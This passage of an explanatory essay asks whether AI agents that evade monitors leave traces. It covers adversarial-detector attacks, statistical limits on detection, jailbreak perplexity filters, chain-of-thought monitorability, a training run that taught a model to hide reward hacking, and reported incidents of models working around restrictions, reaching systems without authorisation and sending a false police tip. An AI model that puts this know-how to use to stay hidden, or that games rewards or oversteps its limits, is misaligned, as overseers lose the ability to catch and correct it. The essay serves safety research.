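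Li and colleagues had also tested Blacklight against adaptive evaders. An evader who knew everything except the secret value could keep the fingerprints different, but soon exceeded the limit on alterations. Three years later, a different strategy succeeded against Blacklight.

An attack that gets past the monitor can still leave traces. The improved attacks learn from rejections, so they have to cause some. If honest users see fewer than one query in 1,000 rejected, an account with dozens of rejections would stand out to anyone who counted them. An evader could spread the queries over many accounts, but a monitor that compares all users' images also records which accounts sent matching ones, and an investigator might use those matches to link the accounts. Someone would have to read the log to do this, though, and the operators in these tests relied on automatic rejection.

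### Planting a weakness

A monitor's operators can also decide in advance what the trace will look like. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) did this by adding deliberate weaknesses, which they called trapdoors, to an image classifier. Trapdoors resemble honeypots in computer security, which are decoys that attract intruders so defenders can spot them.

To protect the label "stop sign", for example, the operators choose a small pattern and train the classifier to answer "stop sign" whenever the pattern appears, whatever else is in the image. They record the values that the pattern produces in one of the classifier's inner layers. The classifier handles ordinary images much as before because they don't contain the pattern.

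An evader who wants another image to pass for a stop sign then has a computer search for a small alteration that produces this label. The search tends to end at the trapdoor because it is the easiest one to find. The altered image produces values in the inner layer similar to the recorded ones, even if it does not contain the pattern itself, and a detector compares the two sets of values.

Trapdoors differ from the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017, whose designers had to guess what mark an attack would leave. With a trapdoor, the evader's own search creates the mark. Detection works even if the evader has the classifier's parameters, as long as the training data and the detector stay secret. Shan and colleagues report that trapdoors detected the leading attacks of the time with high accuracy and little effect on ordinary images.

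Removing the weakness from a copy of the classifier didn't help the evader either, because adversarial examples made on that copy failed to fool the original. An evader who knows about trapdoors can do better by searching for alterations that avoid them. Before publication, the researchers worked with an outside expert who designed attacks against the trapdoors' weak points. They acknowledge that these attacks weakened the defence, and offer only preliminary ideas for a remedy.

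So the trapdoors worked against evaders who took the easiest route, but less well against someone who expected a trap. Tests that tempt an AI model with a planted opportunity have the same weakness if the model can recognise them.

### How long a secret lasts

Supporters of the second view can reply that secrets leak, and that an evader who can't steal one can often discover it by trial and error. Feng's attacks are their best evidence, because the monitor's responses revealed what the evader needed.

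Operators can respond to alarms in ways that reveal less to the evader. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before closing an account, so that the evader can't tell which query caused the alarm. Li and colleagues considered sending suspected evaders misleading answers instead of rejections. They decided against it because producing convincing false answers takes more computing, and because the monitor might accidentally give a useful answer to a real attack. An operator could also record alarms silently and investigate later. Evaders would learn nothing from that, but they could continue in the meantime.

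Operators can also replace the secret. Shan and colleagues point out that they can reset both the trapdoor and the detector if an evader obtains them. A reset makes knowledge of the old pattern useless, but it helps much less against an evader who has learned to avoid trapdoors in general. Blacklight uses a new secret value each day, which has the same limit because it doesn't change how different two queries must be to avoid being matched.

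Some of the tests in this section don't depend on keeping a secret from the evader. PatchCleanser covers the image whether or not the evader expects it, and the comparison of boxes and outlines kept an AUC of 95% against an evader with full access to both programs. These results are the least likely to weaken as evaders learn more about the monitor. But Blacklight also seemed to rest on a conflict that no evader could escape, and nobody has yet reported trying as hard to break the comparison of boxes and outlines as others tried to break Blacklight.

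## How well evasion can be hidden in principle

Blacklight looked secure until another team found a better way to search, so experiments alone can't settle how well an evader could hide. Statistical theory sets limits that hold for every monitor and every evader, including ones nobody has built yet. This theory comes from research on hidden messages and sensor tampering, and that research doesn't cover AI agents that evade their own monitors.

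### The best possible test

Suppose a monitor reads a record x, such as the log of one task. Let P₀(x) be the probability that ordinary behaviour would produce this record, and P₁(x) the probability that a certain kind of evasion would. The likelihood ratio is

Λ(x) = P₁(x) / P₀(x)

The likelihood-ratio test raises an alarm when Λ(x) is above a threshold. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no other test has a higher detection rate at the same false-alarm rate. Flagging a record x adds P₁(x) to the detection rate and P₀(x) to the false-alarm rate, so a monitor gets the most detections for a given false-alarm rate by flagging the records with the highest ratios first.

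Real monitors rarely know either probability, so they do worse than this test. The test gives an upper bound on detection, because an evader who can get past it can get past any monitor that reads the same record.

How high the ceiling is depends on how much P₀ and P₁ differ. KL divergence measures this as the average logarithm of the ratio between them, over ordinary records:

KL(P₀‖P₁) = Σ P₀(x) · log(P₀(x) / P₁(x))

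With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In 1998, Christian Cachin applied this measure to steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking material such as a photograph. He treated detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that the material is innocent or that it contains a message. If the divergence is zero, no test beats guessing, so an observer who flags 1% of innocent photographs will also flag 1% of those with a message.

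Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, use a more general version of this limit. If α is the false-alarm rate and β is the share of attempts that the monitor misses, then every test obeys

α · log(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) · log((1 − α) / β) ≤ KL(P₀‖P₁)

For example, if the divergence is 0.01 nats, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate can detect at most about 3% of attempts. At a divergence of 1 nat, the limit is about 65%.

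### A game with two states

Franzmeyer and colleagues study an attacker who tampers with what an AI agent observes. The agent tries to earn rewards while checking its observations for signs of tampering, so here the AI agent is the monitor and the attacker is the evader.

The paper's simplest example is a one-step game. It starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and chooses between two actions. The average rewards in the paper are consistent with the right action earning 2 points in A and half a point in B, and a wrong action earning nothing. Without an attacker, the victim always chooses correctly and earns an average of 1/3 · 2 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 1 point.

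An attacker who always swaps the two states makes the victim choose wrongly every time, so it earns nothing. But the victim now sees A two thirds of the time instead of one third. The divergence is

1/3 · log(1/2) + 2/3 · log(2) ≈ 0.231 nats

(The paper puts it at about 0.11, but its own probabilities give 0.231.)

If the victim plays repeatedly, each A doubles the odds of an attack and each B halves them, so the best test counts the A's. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the share of attacks that this test misses shrinks roughly as e^(−n · KL), where n is the number of observations. For the swap, this gives about 1% after 20 observations.

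That formula is a rule of thumb for long runs and is optimistic for a run of only 20 rounds. A victim who raises the alarm after seeing A at least nine times in 20 rounds misses 1.3% of attacks but raises a false alarm in 19% of ordinary runs. With 40 rounds and a threshold of 20, the victim misses about 1% of attacks and raises a false alarm in about 2% of ordinary runs.

The attacker can also leave the frequencies unchanged. It always shows B when the true state is A, and shows A half the time when the true state is B. The victim then sees A in 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3 of rounds, just as it would without an attack. It chooses correctly only when the state is B and the attacker leaves the observation alone, which happens in a third of rounds, so it earns an average of 1/6 of a point. The victim loses five sixths of its reward and cannot detect the attack from its observations, however many it collects.

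An attacker can also choose something in between. The table uses the rule of thumb for its last column.

| How often the attacker disguises B | How often the victim sees A | Victim's average reward | Divergence (nats) | Observations until misses fall to about 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0.17 | 0 | Never |
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.009 | 490 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.08 | 0.057 | 81 |
| 100% | 67% | 0 | 0.231 | 20 |

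The example supports the second view, that evasion can pass as ordinary, but it also shows that hiding limits the damage an attacker can do. A perfectly concealed attack leaves the victim with a sixth of its reward. To take that sixth too, the attacker has to leave a trace that a patient victim will find.

It also contains an argument for the third view. The divergence is zero only for the record that the victim reads, which in this game is a list of observed states. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim can't rely on seeing its true rewards while it is under attack. If it could, a single reward of zero would expose the same attack, because the victim never chooses wrongly in ordinary play. The attack would produce a reward of zero in two rounds out of three. In an earlier version of the paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend giving agents some source of information that an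 attacker can't tamper with.

### Attacks on simulated machines

A longer task is harder for the attacker because each observation has to make sense given the previous one and the victim's last action. Earlier attacks ignored this. In CartPole, a task in which the victim moves a cart to keep a pole upright, one made the cart appear to jump sideways. Each false observation was close to the truth, but the sequence was physically impossible.

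Franzmeyer and colleagues built a perfect attack for CartPole and three other simulated tasks. The attacker first shows the victim a mirror image of the true starting position, which is equally likely to occur. From then on, the attacker shows the victim only a separate simulation that responds to the victim's actions. In CartPole, the victim balances the pole in this simulation while the pole in the actual task falls over.

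They also trained a second kind of attack, which could depart slightly from realistic observations if doing so caused enough damage. They adjusted the permitted departure to the sensitivity of the victim's detector, so this attacker was an adaptive evader. The detector was trained on ordinary runs and scored how unusual each step was. A further rule added up the scores, with a threshold that about 3% of ordinary runs would cross.

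The table shows the percentage of runs that the detector flagged. The results are for the larger of two limits on how far the older and constrained attacks could alter an observation.

| Task | Older attacks | Constrained attack | Perfect attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| CartPole | 100 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 100 | 0 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
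| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 95.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

The detector flagged the perfect attacks about as often as it flagged ordinary runs, as the theory predicts. It caught the older attacks almost every time. With the smaller limit, it caught between 76% and 100% of them. One of these lowered the victim's CartPole score only from 500 to 485, and the detector still caught it 87% of the time.

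The constrained attacks on HalfCheetah looked too normal. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs, so the detector should have flagged about 31 of them by mistake, but it flagged none. An operator who counted the flags would have noticed that something was wrong. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's attacks on altered photographs also looked too normal. Tuning behaviour to get a low score from one detector doesn't necessarily make it match the ordinary distribution, and the likelihood-ratio test would detect the difference.

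Staying hidden weakened the attacks more on some tasks than on others. On CartPole it made very little difference. The older attacks cut the victim's score from 500 to between 9 and 18, the constrained attack cut it to 11, and the perfect attack cut it to 30. On Hopper, the perfect attack only cut the score from 958 to 679, while the older attack cut it to −761.

Ten graduate students also watched short clips of two of the tasks and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They rejected 34% of the ordinary clips, 32% of those with a constrained attack and more than 80% of those with an older attack. The study is too small to show that people can't see the constrained attacks. With at most 120 verdicts on each kind of clip, it could have missed a real gap of ten percentage points, and the eyeglass study found gaps of about that size with 301 people. The CartPole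 clips were also only ten frames long, so viewers had little to judge from.

The 2022 version of the paper proves that some environments don't allow perfect attacks. The simplest is one that always starts in the same position and responds to each action in exactly one way. The victim can then calculate what it should see next, so any false observation reveals the attack. Evaders therefore need some randomness in ordinary behaviour to stay undetected. The perfect attacks on the four tasks worked because the starting positions varied symmetrically.

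Similar trade-offs arise when an attacker interferes with a system's actions instead of its observations. In *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) looked for the most damaging attack that stays stealthy. One of their methods restricted which actions the attacker could substitute.

### How small traces add up

An evader who can't match ordinary behaviour exactly leaves a slight trace each time, and a monitor that keeps its records can add these up. Suppose that honest agents skip a required check in 10% of tasks by mistake, and an evader wants to skip some extra ones on purpose. In 100 tasks, an honest agent will skip about 10 checks, give or take 3. In 10,000 tasks it will skip about 1,000, give or take 30, and in a million about 100,000, give or take 300. (These margins are one standard deviation, the usual measure of random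 variation.)

An evader can add about one standard deviation of extra skips to the total without much risk. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best test based on the total will catch this evader only about 9% of the time. The evader can therefore hide 3 extra skips in 100 tasks, 30 in 10,000 and 300 in a million. The number of hidden skips grows, but their rate falls from 3% of tasks to 0.3% and then 0.03%.

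Researchers in steganography call this the square-root law, because the amount that someone can safely hide grows with the square root of the volume of material. It follows from a short calculation. Suppose an evader alters each of n independent records by a small amount δ, which adds a divergence of roughly c · δ² per record, where c depends on the material. Divergences of independent records add up, so to keep the total below a limit ε, the evader needs

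n · c · δ² ≤ ε, and therefore n · δ ≤ √(ε · n / c)

The left side of the second inequality is the total amount of alteration. With 100 times as many records, the evader can hide only ten times as much.

The law depends on the square in c · δ². Divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't go any lower, so zero alteration is the minimum of the curve. A smooth curve is almost flat near its minimum and rises with the square of the distance from it. In the two-state game, moving the frequency of A halfway from 33% to 67% produced a divergence of 0.057 nats, about a quarter of the 0.231 produced by the full move.

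Ker (2009), in *Locally Square Distortion and Batch Steganographic Capacity*, used this squared relationship to work out the consequences for a message spread over many objects. In a later dissertation, Filler proved the square-root law under very mild assumptions about the material and the hiding method, and reported that experiments confirmed it. Filler calls the result counterintuitive because one might expect twice as many photographs to hold a message twice as long.

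For monitoring, the law supports a modest version of the first view, that evasion leaves detectable traces. Someone who evades imperfectly and at a constant rate will eventually become detectable, however small each trace is. Tramèr's theorem about detectors doesn't rule this out, because it applies to programs that judge one image at a time. Operators who handle many records have an advantage in detecting evasion, provided they store the records and know which ones to count together.

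### When the law doesn't apply

The square root law doesn't apply to an evader who matches ordinary behaviour exactly. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, note that a perfect system can hide an amount of information proportional to the amount of material. The attacker who preserves the frequencies of A and B, for example, can continue for a million rounds at the same rate. But they think it unlikely that anyone will build a perfect system for material as complex as digital media, because in practice neither the person hiding a message nor the person looking for it knows exactly what ordinary material looks like.

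That ignorance also limits the monitor, so the law can understate how much evasion can be hidden. In the example of the skipped checks, the monitor knew that honest agents skip exactly 10%. Suppose the honest rate instead drifts between 9% and 11% as the tasks change. Over a million tasks, honest agents could then skip anywhere from about 90,000 to 110,000 checks, and even 5,000 extra skips might not stand out. More records help only if the monitor can use them to learn more about the honest rate, which may be difficult when monitoring AI agents.

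Theory also does not guarantee that anyone will find a difference that exists. The statistical test by Grosse and colleagues, for instance, missed 10,000 altered photographs. The likelihood-ratio test would require the probability of every possible photograph, which nobody can calculate.

Some evaders can hide less than the law suggests. If an event never appears in ordinary records, a single occurrence exposes the evader, however much ordinary activity surrounds it. For example, an agent is exposed if it opens a file that no honest agent ever opens. Operators can create such events by planting a file that no task requires.

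One-off evasion is more worrying. The law limits the total an evader can hide over many records, but some evaders need to succeed only once. A single extra skipped check among a million tasks barely changes the totals, so a monitor can detect it only if that record looks odd on its own or its consequences look odd.

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) considers an adversary who sees a whole sample of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, then shifts some of them by a fixed amount. Smirnov derives precise thresholds, based on the size of the shift and the share of numbers it affects, at which detection becomes impossible. Seeing the sample first lets the adversary choose the numbers for which a shift will be least noticeable. An agent that waited for a convenient task before misbehaving would have a similar advantage.

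### Rare evasion and false alarms

Even an accurate detector can be of little use when evasion is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million records are evasive, and that a detector catches 90% of these with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It correctly flags 90 records, but it also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. At five minutes each, reviewing all 10,089 alarms would take about 840 hours.

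Improving the detection rate hardly changes this. A detector that caught all 100 evasive records would still raise 9,999 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one ordinary record in 11,000. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson made this argument about software that looks for intruders in computer networks, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such software.

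Whether evasion is detectable depends on which records the operator checks as well as on the test. A test that is useless for screening every record can work well in an investigation. Suppose an investigator already has reason to suspect a group of 100 records, ten of which are evasive. The same detector would catch nine of them and raise about one false alarm, so nine in ten of its alarms would be correct.

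Operators can also apply a second test to whatever the first one flags. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it will keep 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Nearly half of the remaining alarms will be correct. In practice, two tests that use the same record often make the same mistakes, because an unusual but honest record may trigger both.

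Longer observation can also greatly reduce false alarms, as the game with two states shows. Suppose there are a million victims, and an attacker swaps the observations of 100 of them. If each victim raises an alarm when it has seen A at least 17 times in 30 rounds, the detection rate is 91% and the false-alarm rate is 0.7%, which gives 91 true alarms and about 7,200 false ones. With 60 rounds and a threshold of 35, the detection rate is 93% and the false-alarm rate is 0.006%, which gives 93 true alarms and about 62 false ones.

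Doubling the number of observations has cut false alarms by a factor of more than 100. But more observations only help if the attacker keeps leaving the same trace in the same victim's record. If an attacker tampered with only one round per victim, the test would have almost no evidence to combine.

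## What traces monitored language models leave

An agent built on a language model leaves a written record of nearly everything it does, because its instructions, commands and reasoning are all text that its developer can store and search. If the agent tries to evade oversight, some of that text may be strange enough to reveal the attempt, and some may state the plan outright. A person or a program still has to read the text to detect the evasion.

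### Text that reads strangely

A language model writes by prediction. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picks one. Researchers can use the same probabilities to measure how unexpected an existing text is. They call this measure perplexity. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gave each token after processing the ones before it. If every token had a 1 in 20 chance, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary English usually scores in the tens, while a jumble of unrelated tokens can score in the thousands.

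In 2023, gibberish in prompts became a way to catch attacks on chatbots. Zou and colleagues had shown that a computer could search for a string of characters that made a chatbot answer a request it would normally refuse. The search kept changes that made an answer more likely and did not reward readable text, so the strings came out as gibberish. Early adversarial patches had garish colours for much the same reason.

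Alon and Kamfonas (*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, 2023) scored prompts with GPT-2, a small older model, and found that prompts containing attack strings had extremely high perplexity. Some harmless prompts did too, so a simple threshold raised too many false alarms. A classifier that also used prompt length solved most of this problem and caught most of the attacks.

Perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, so a short jumble can be hard to detect in a long one. Suppose ordinary text has a perplexity of 30 and a jumble of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 10,000. Adding the jumble to 40 ordinary tokens gives the whole prompt a perplexity of about 210, but adding it to 400 gives only about 40, which is unremarkable.

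Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, therefore also measured perplexity over short stretches of each prompt. Their filters caught the attacks of the time but flagged about one in ten ordinary requests. They then simulated an adaptive evader by making the attack search favor low-perplexity strings as well. The search struggled to find strings that got past the filter and still worked on the chatbot, as the first view predicts.

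That advantage didn't last. Later attacks read much more like ordinary prose, in some cases because another language model had written them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve recent defences against attacks on language models. Attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the twelve were detectors separate from the model, and they failed much as detectors of altered images had.

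These results provide little evidence about whether an agent evading oversight would leave detectable traces, because people designed the attacks and a language model was the target. The gibberish came from a search through raw tokens, while an agent normally generates text from its own predictions, which makes the text fluent.

KL divergence, the measure of difference between two distributions, makes this more precise. Suppose a source Q writes text and a model P scores it. The average surprise per text, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability, is

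H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

H(Q), the entropy, measures how varied the source's own writing is. The second term is the extra surprise when the scoring model's probabilities differ from the source's, and it is zero if the same model writes and scores the text from the same context. A monitor built on a similar model should therefore give an agent's prose ordinary scores on average, whatever the prose is about. Perplexity might expose an agent that used gibberish to fool its monitor, but a misleading sentence in good English needn't have an unusual score.

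### Plans in the chain of thought

A monitor that reads the chain of thought for its meaning can catch a stated plan, such as deleting a failing test.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons to expect that a model's plans to evade oversight will appear in its chain of thought. Models can't do some hard tasks without writing out their reasoning, and they tend to write it out even when they don't need to.

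The way most current models are built limits how much work they can do without writing it down. Before producing each token, the model passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, each of which can build on the results of the previous one. A model with L layers can therefore do roughly L sequential steps before the next token. A longer calculation has to pass through the text, because only a written token can carry a finished result back to the first layer. A calculation of T sequential steps thus needs at least about T/L tokens, which is 50 tokens for 5,000 steps in a 100-layer model.

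A monitor can count on a model writing out its plan only when the plan is too long to work out without writing. Deleting a test takes hardly any planning, so a model may not need to write anything first. Even when a model must write something, a reader may not be able to understand it, because a token can carry a result forward without being the English word for that result. Monitors currently rely on models reasoning in ordinary language. Models learned to do this from human text, but their design doesn't require it.

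Jordan Taylor, who works on monitoring at AISI, wrote in a personal note in May 2026 that overseers can usually catch models that deliberately do bad things, for example because the models reveal it in their reasoning or admit it. Taylor called oversight then "pretty decent", but warned that it could become much harder as models get better at subverting it and take on tasks that people find harder to follow.

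### Measuring how much the reasoning reveals

To test a monitor, researchers have to know which runs contained misbehaviour without relying on the chain of thought. One approach is to give a model an ordinary main task and a secret harmful side task whose success they can check directly. They then give a monitor the model's reasoning and see whether it detects the side task. Comparing the results with those of a monitor that sees only the actions shows how much the reasoning adds.

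According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), measuring how well AI monitors perform could help developers decide how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and could show what makes one system harder to monitor than another.

A monitor's measured detection rate depends on the labels being right. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the researchers' check labels all 100 as cheating, along with 5% of the 900 honest runs. A perfect monitor would flag only the 100 real cases out of the 145 labelled as cheating, so its detection rate would appear to be 69%. In open-ended tasks, where researchers often have to use rules of thumb to decide what counts as cheating, a low score may partly reflect bad labels.

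Even so, a fall in scores on the same test from one model to the next is informative, and OpenAI has reported one for its model Astra. According to the model's system card (the safety document published with it), quoted in the LessWrong essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought on OpenAI's standard tests contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The essay predicts that reading models' reasoning will probably never be easier than it is now, and that within a year this method very likely won't be able to do the job OpenAI relies on it for.

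That forecast goes well beyond what was measured. A chain of thought can become less incriminating because the model needs less writing to carry out the same plan, because training has discouraged certain statements, or because the model leaves things out on purpose. These causes need different remedies, and a lower test score doesn't distinguish between them.

OpenAI has also tested whether models can deliberately leave things out of their reasoning, by measuring how well they follow instructions about what that reasoning should look like. The models did surprisingly badly. OpenAI considered this good news, because a model that can't shape its reasoning when asked may also be unable to disguise it from a monitor. In two families of models with public weights, larger models had somewhat more control, though the gains shrank at larger sizes. Control fell quickly with more training after the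 initial stage and with more computation spent on each answer.

But not every model has this weakness. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning, stronger than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet. Cheng adds that Gemini models generally control their reasoning better than OpenAI's do. A developer that relied on its models being bad at disguise would need to test each one.

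AISI's evidence covers models from more than one company. In pre-release tests, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can also fail when the chain of thought is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Because the monitored system writes this trace itself, it may be a less complete account of what the agent did than a record of its commands.

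### A penalty that removed the trace

Models can stop mentioning their misbehaviour without being skilled at disguise. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the behaviour in high-scoring attempts becomes more common. Sometimes a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as by deleting a failing test. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers try to prevent it by having the grader subtract points for any shortcuts it detects.

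If the grader also sees the reasoning, a model can lose points for mentioning a shortcut that the grader would otherwise have missed. Suppose that an honest attempt passes 60% of the time and a shortcut passes 90% of the time. A pass earns one point, and the grader subtracts half a point whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. The average scores are then:

| Behaviour | Grader reads the reasoning | Grader doesn't read it |
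|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When the grader reads the model's reasoning, taking a shortcut without mentioning it scores best, so training makes unmentioned shortcuts more common. Mentioning a shortcut doesn't affect the score if the grader doesn't read the reasoning, so training doesn't favour hiding it. The model still takes shortcuts in that case, but they remain visible in its reasoning.

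The figures from the real run, which Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), fit this pattern. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

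If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were about 1,260 at the end. The number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned fell by about 10%, from 888 to about 801. Anyone who tracked only the model's words would have seen that drop and concluded that the penalty was working.

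That drop is much smaller than the 61% fall in hacking words, possibly because many of the remaining mentions had become shorter or vaguer. If so, a monitor that searched for particular words would have lost more of the trace than one that could interpret the reasoning.

None of this required the model to represent the monitor or intend to fool it. If a model sometimes leaves a shortcut out of its reasoning by chance, those attempts will score better, and training will reinforce whatever produced them. The eyeglass generator had no intentions either. It learned to get past a detector because Sharif and colleagues deliberately included the detector in its training, whereas Google exposed the model's reasoning to the grader by mistake.

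Google's analysis covers one small run that wasn't part of any production model. In a similar run where the grader no longer saw the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, and makes it less likely that models just mention shortcuts less as training goes on. Some of the solutions counted as silent shortcuts may have been honest ones with misleading features, but such errors would have had to become much more common to explain the whole rise in silent shortcuts.

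The shortcuts also still left traces in the solutions, which is how Google could tell that the model was taking more of them. A monitor could have found evidence of them by comparing the reasoning with the finished work. Shortcuts are easier to detect this way when they leave a recognisable mark, such as a deleted test, than when the result looks like honest work of poor quality.

This weakens the reassurance from OpenAI's test of control, which measures whether a model can keep a subject out of its reasoning when told to. The penalty changed what the model did by default, and a model that fails the test may still lose the habit of mentioning a subject after enough training.

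*Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned in 2025 that the trace might be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Developers could go further and train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sets three requirements for such training. It should improve monitorability in even the least monitorable runs, not just on average, it should leave useful abilities largely intact, and it shouldn't make the model better at manipulating its own reasoning.

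The last requirement is the hardest to meet. A model could learn to produce reasoning that looks easy to monitor while keeping the ability to leave out whatever matters. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts in training, to avoid teaching the model to evade that particular monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee that a model meets this requirement. A high monitorability score after such training would be strong evidence only if researchers also tested the model on misbehaviour they could confirm from its actions.

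### Records that nobody had read

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one page had a form for tips. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms.

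According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam and never reached a detective.

Two sets of records contained the submission all along. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) notes that Anthropic found it in its own test logs, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's tip records. Comparing the message with the page would also have revealed a problem, because the model wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description", but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of the killer.

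Nothing in these accounts suggests that the model was trying to evade a monitor. The case shows how long an obvious trace can go unread even when the model has done nothing to hide it.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in one of their tools. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model which can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

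*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) also reports that agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form, none of which the department processed. A random check is more likely to catch repeated actions like these. A developer that read a random 1% of its logs would have a 1% chance of finding the single false tip, but an 18% chance of finding at least one of the visa applications if each came from a separate run.

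A developer can search for something specific instead of sampling at random. Anthropic did this in July 2026, when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs for signs that models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been closed. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), the review found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

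But a search of this kind detects only the behavior it was designed to detect. The model that sent the false tip was supposed to be on the internet, so a search for forbidden access would not be expected to flag it. That run was unusual because of the content of one form.

Reviews can also be enormous. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a later two-stage search whose first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total, for a closer look. Reading those at five minutes each would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work. Anthropic used its own models for much of the analysis, along with tools for examining what happens inside a model. Its investigation of past evasion therefore depends partly on the same kind of fallible model as its live monitoring.

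Even a relevant chain of thought may not contain what a monitor is checking for. In one of the cases The Next Web describes, the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. A monitor looking for a stated intention to cause harm could have missed this reasoning, while one that compared the model's belief with the evidence would have had reason to raise an alarm.

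Some conduct sets off an alarm at once. AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because its staff had misconfigured it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually triggered a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. The attempt did no damage. The alert didn't depend on anyone understanding the model's reasoning, because an outside program was trying to reach systems it wasn't supposed to access.

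For less obvious cheating, AISI used a monitor that it revised several times to reduce false alarms. AISI then checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. Anthropic's list should also be treated as a lower bound, because it covers the cases the company has identified so far. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

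## Where the comparison with monitored AI holds and where it breaks down

Researchers who test glasses, makeup and patches alter an existing face or photograph. An AI agent writes most of its own record, which can make evasion harder to detect than the camera research suggests. But its developer can also run it again in another setting, which can make evasion easier to detect.

### What carries over

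An agent's monitor is usually a learned model with blind spots, like a face recognition system. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* estimates a 35% chance that nobody ever solves this problem. A later FAR.AI essay, *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, describes a weak monitor that approved faulty code even though its instructions warned about that kind of fault.

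Serving several aims at once can also make an agent perform worse. The size of this effect depends on how much freedom the task leaves, so the numbers from the eyeglass study don't transfer.

### A record with no clean original

Someone who takes off a pair of adversarial glasses reveals their ordinary face. An agent's log has no unaltered version that a monitor could compare it with to see what the agent would have written if it weren't evading. This makes evasion harder to detect from the agent's own text.

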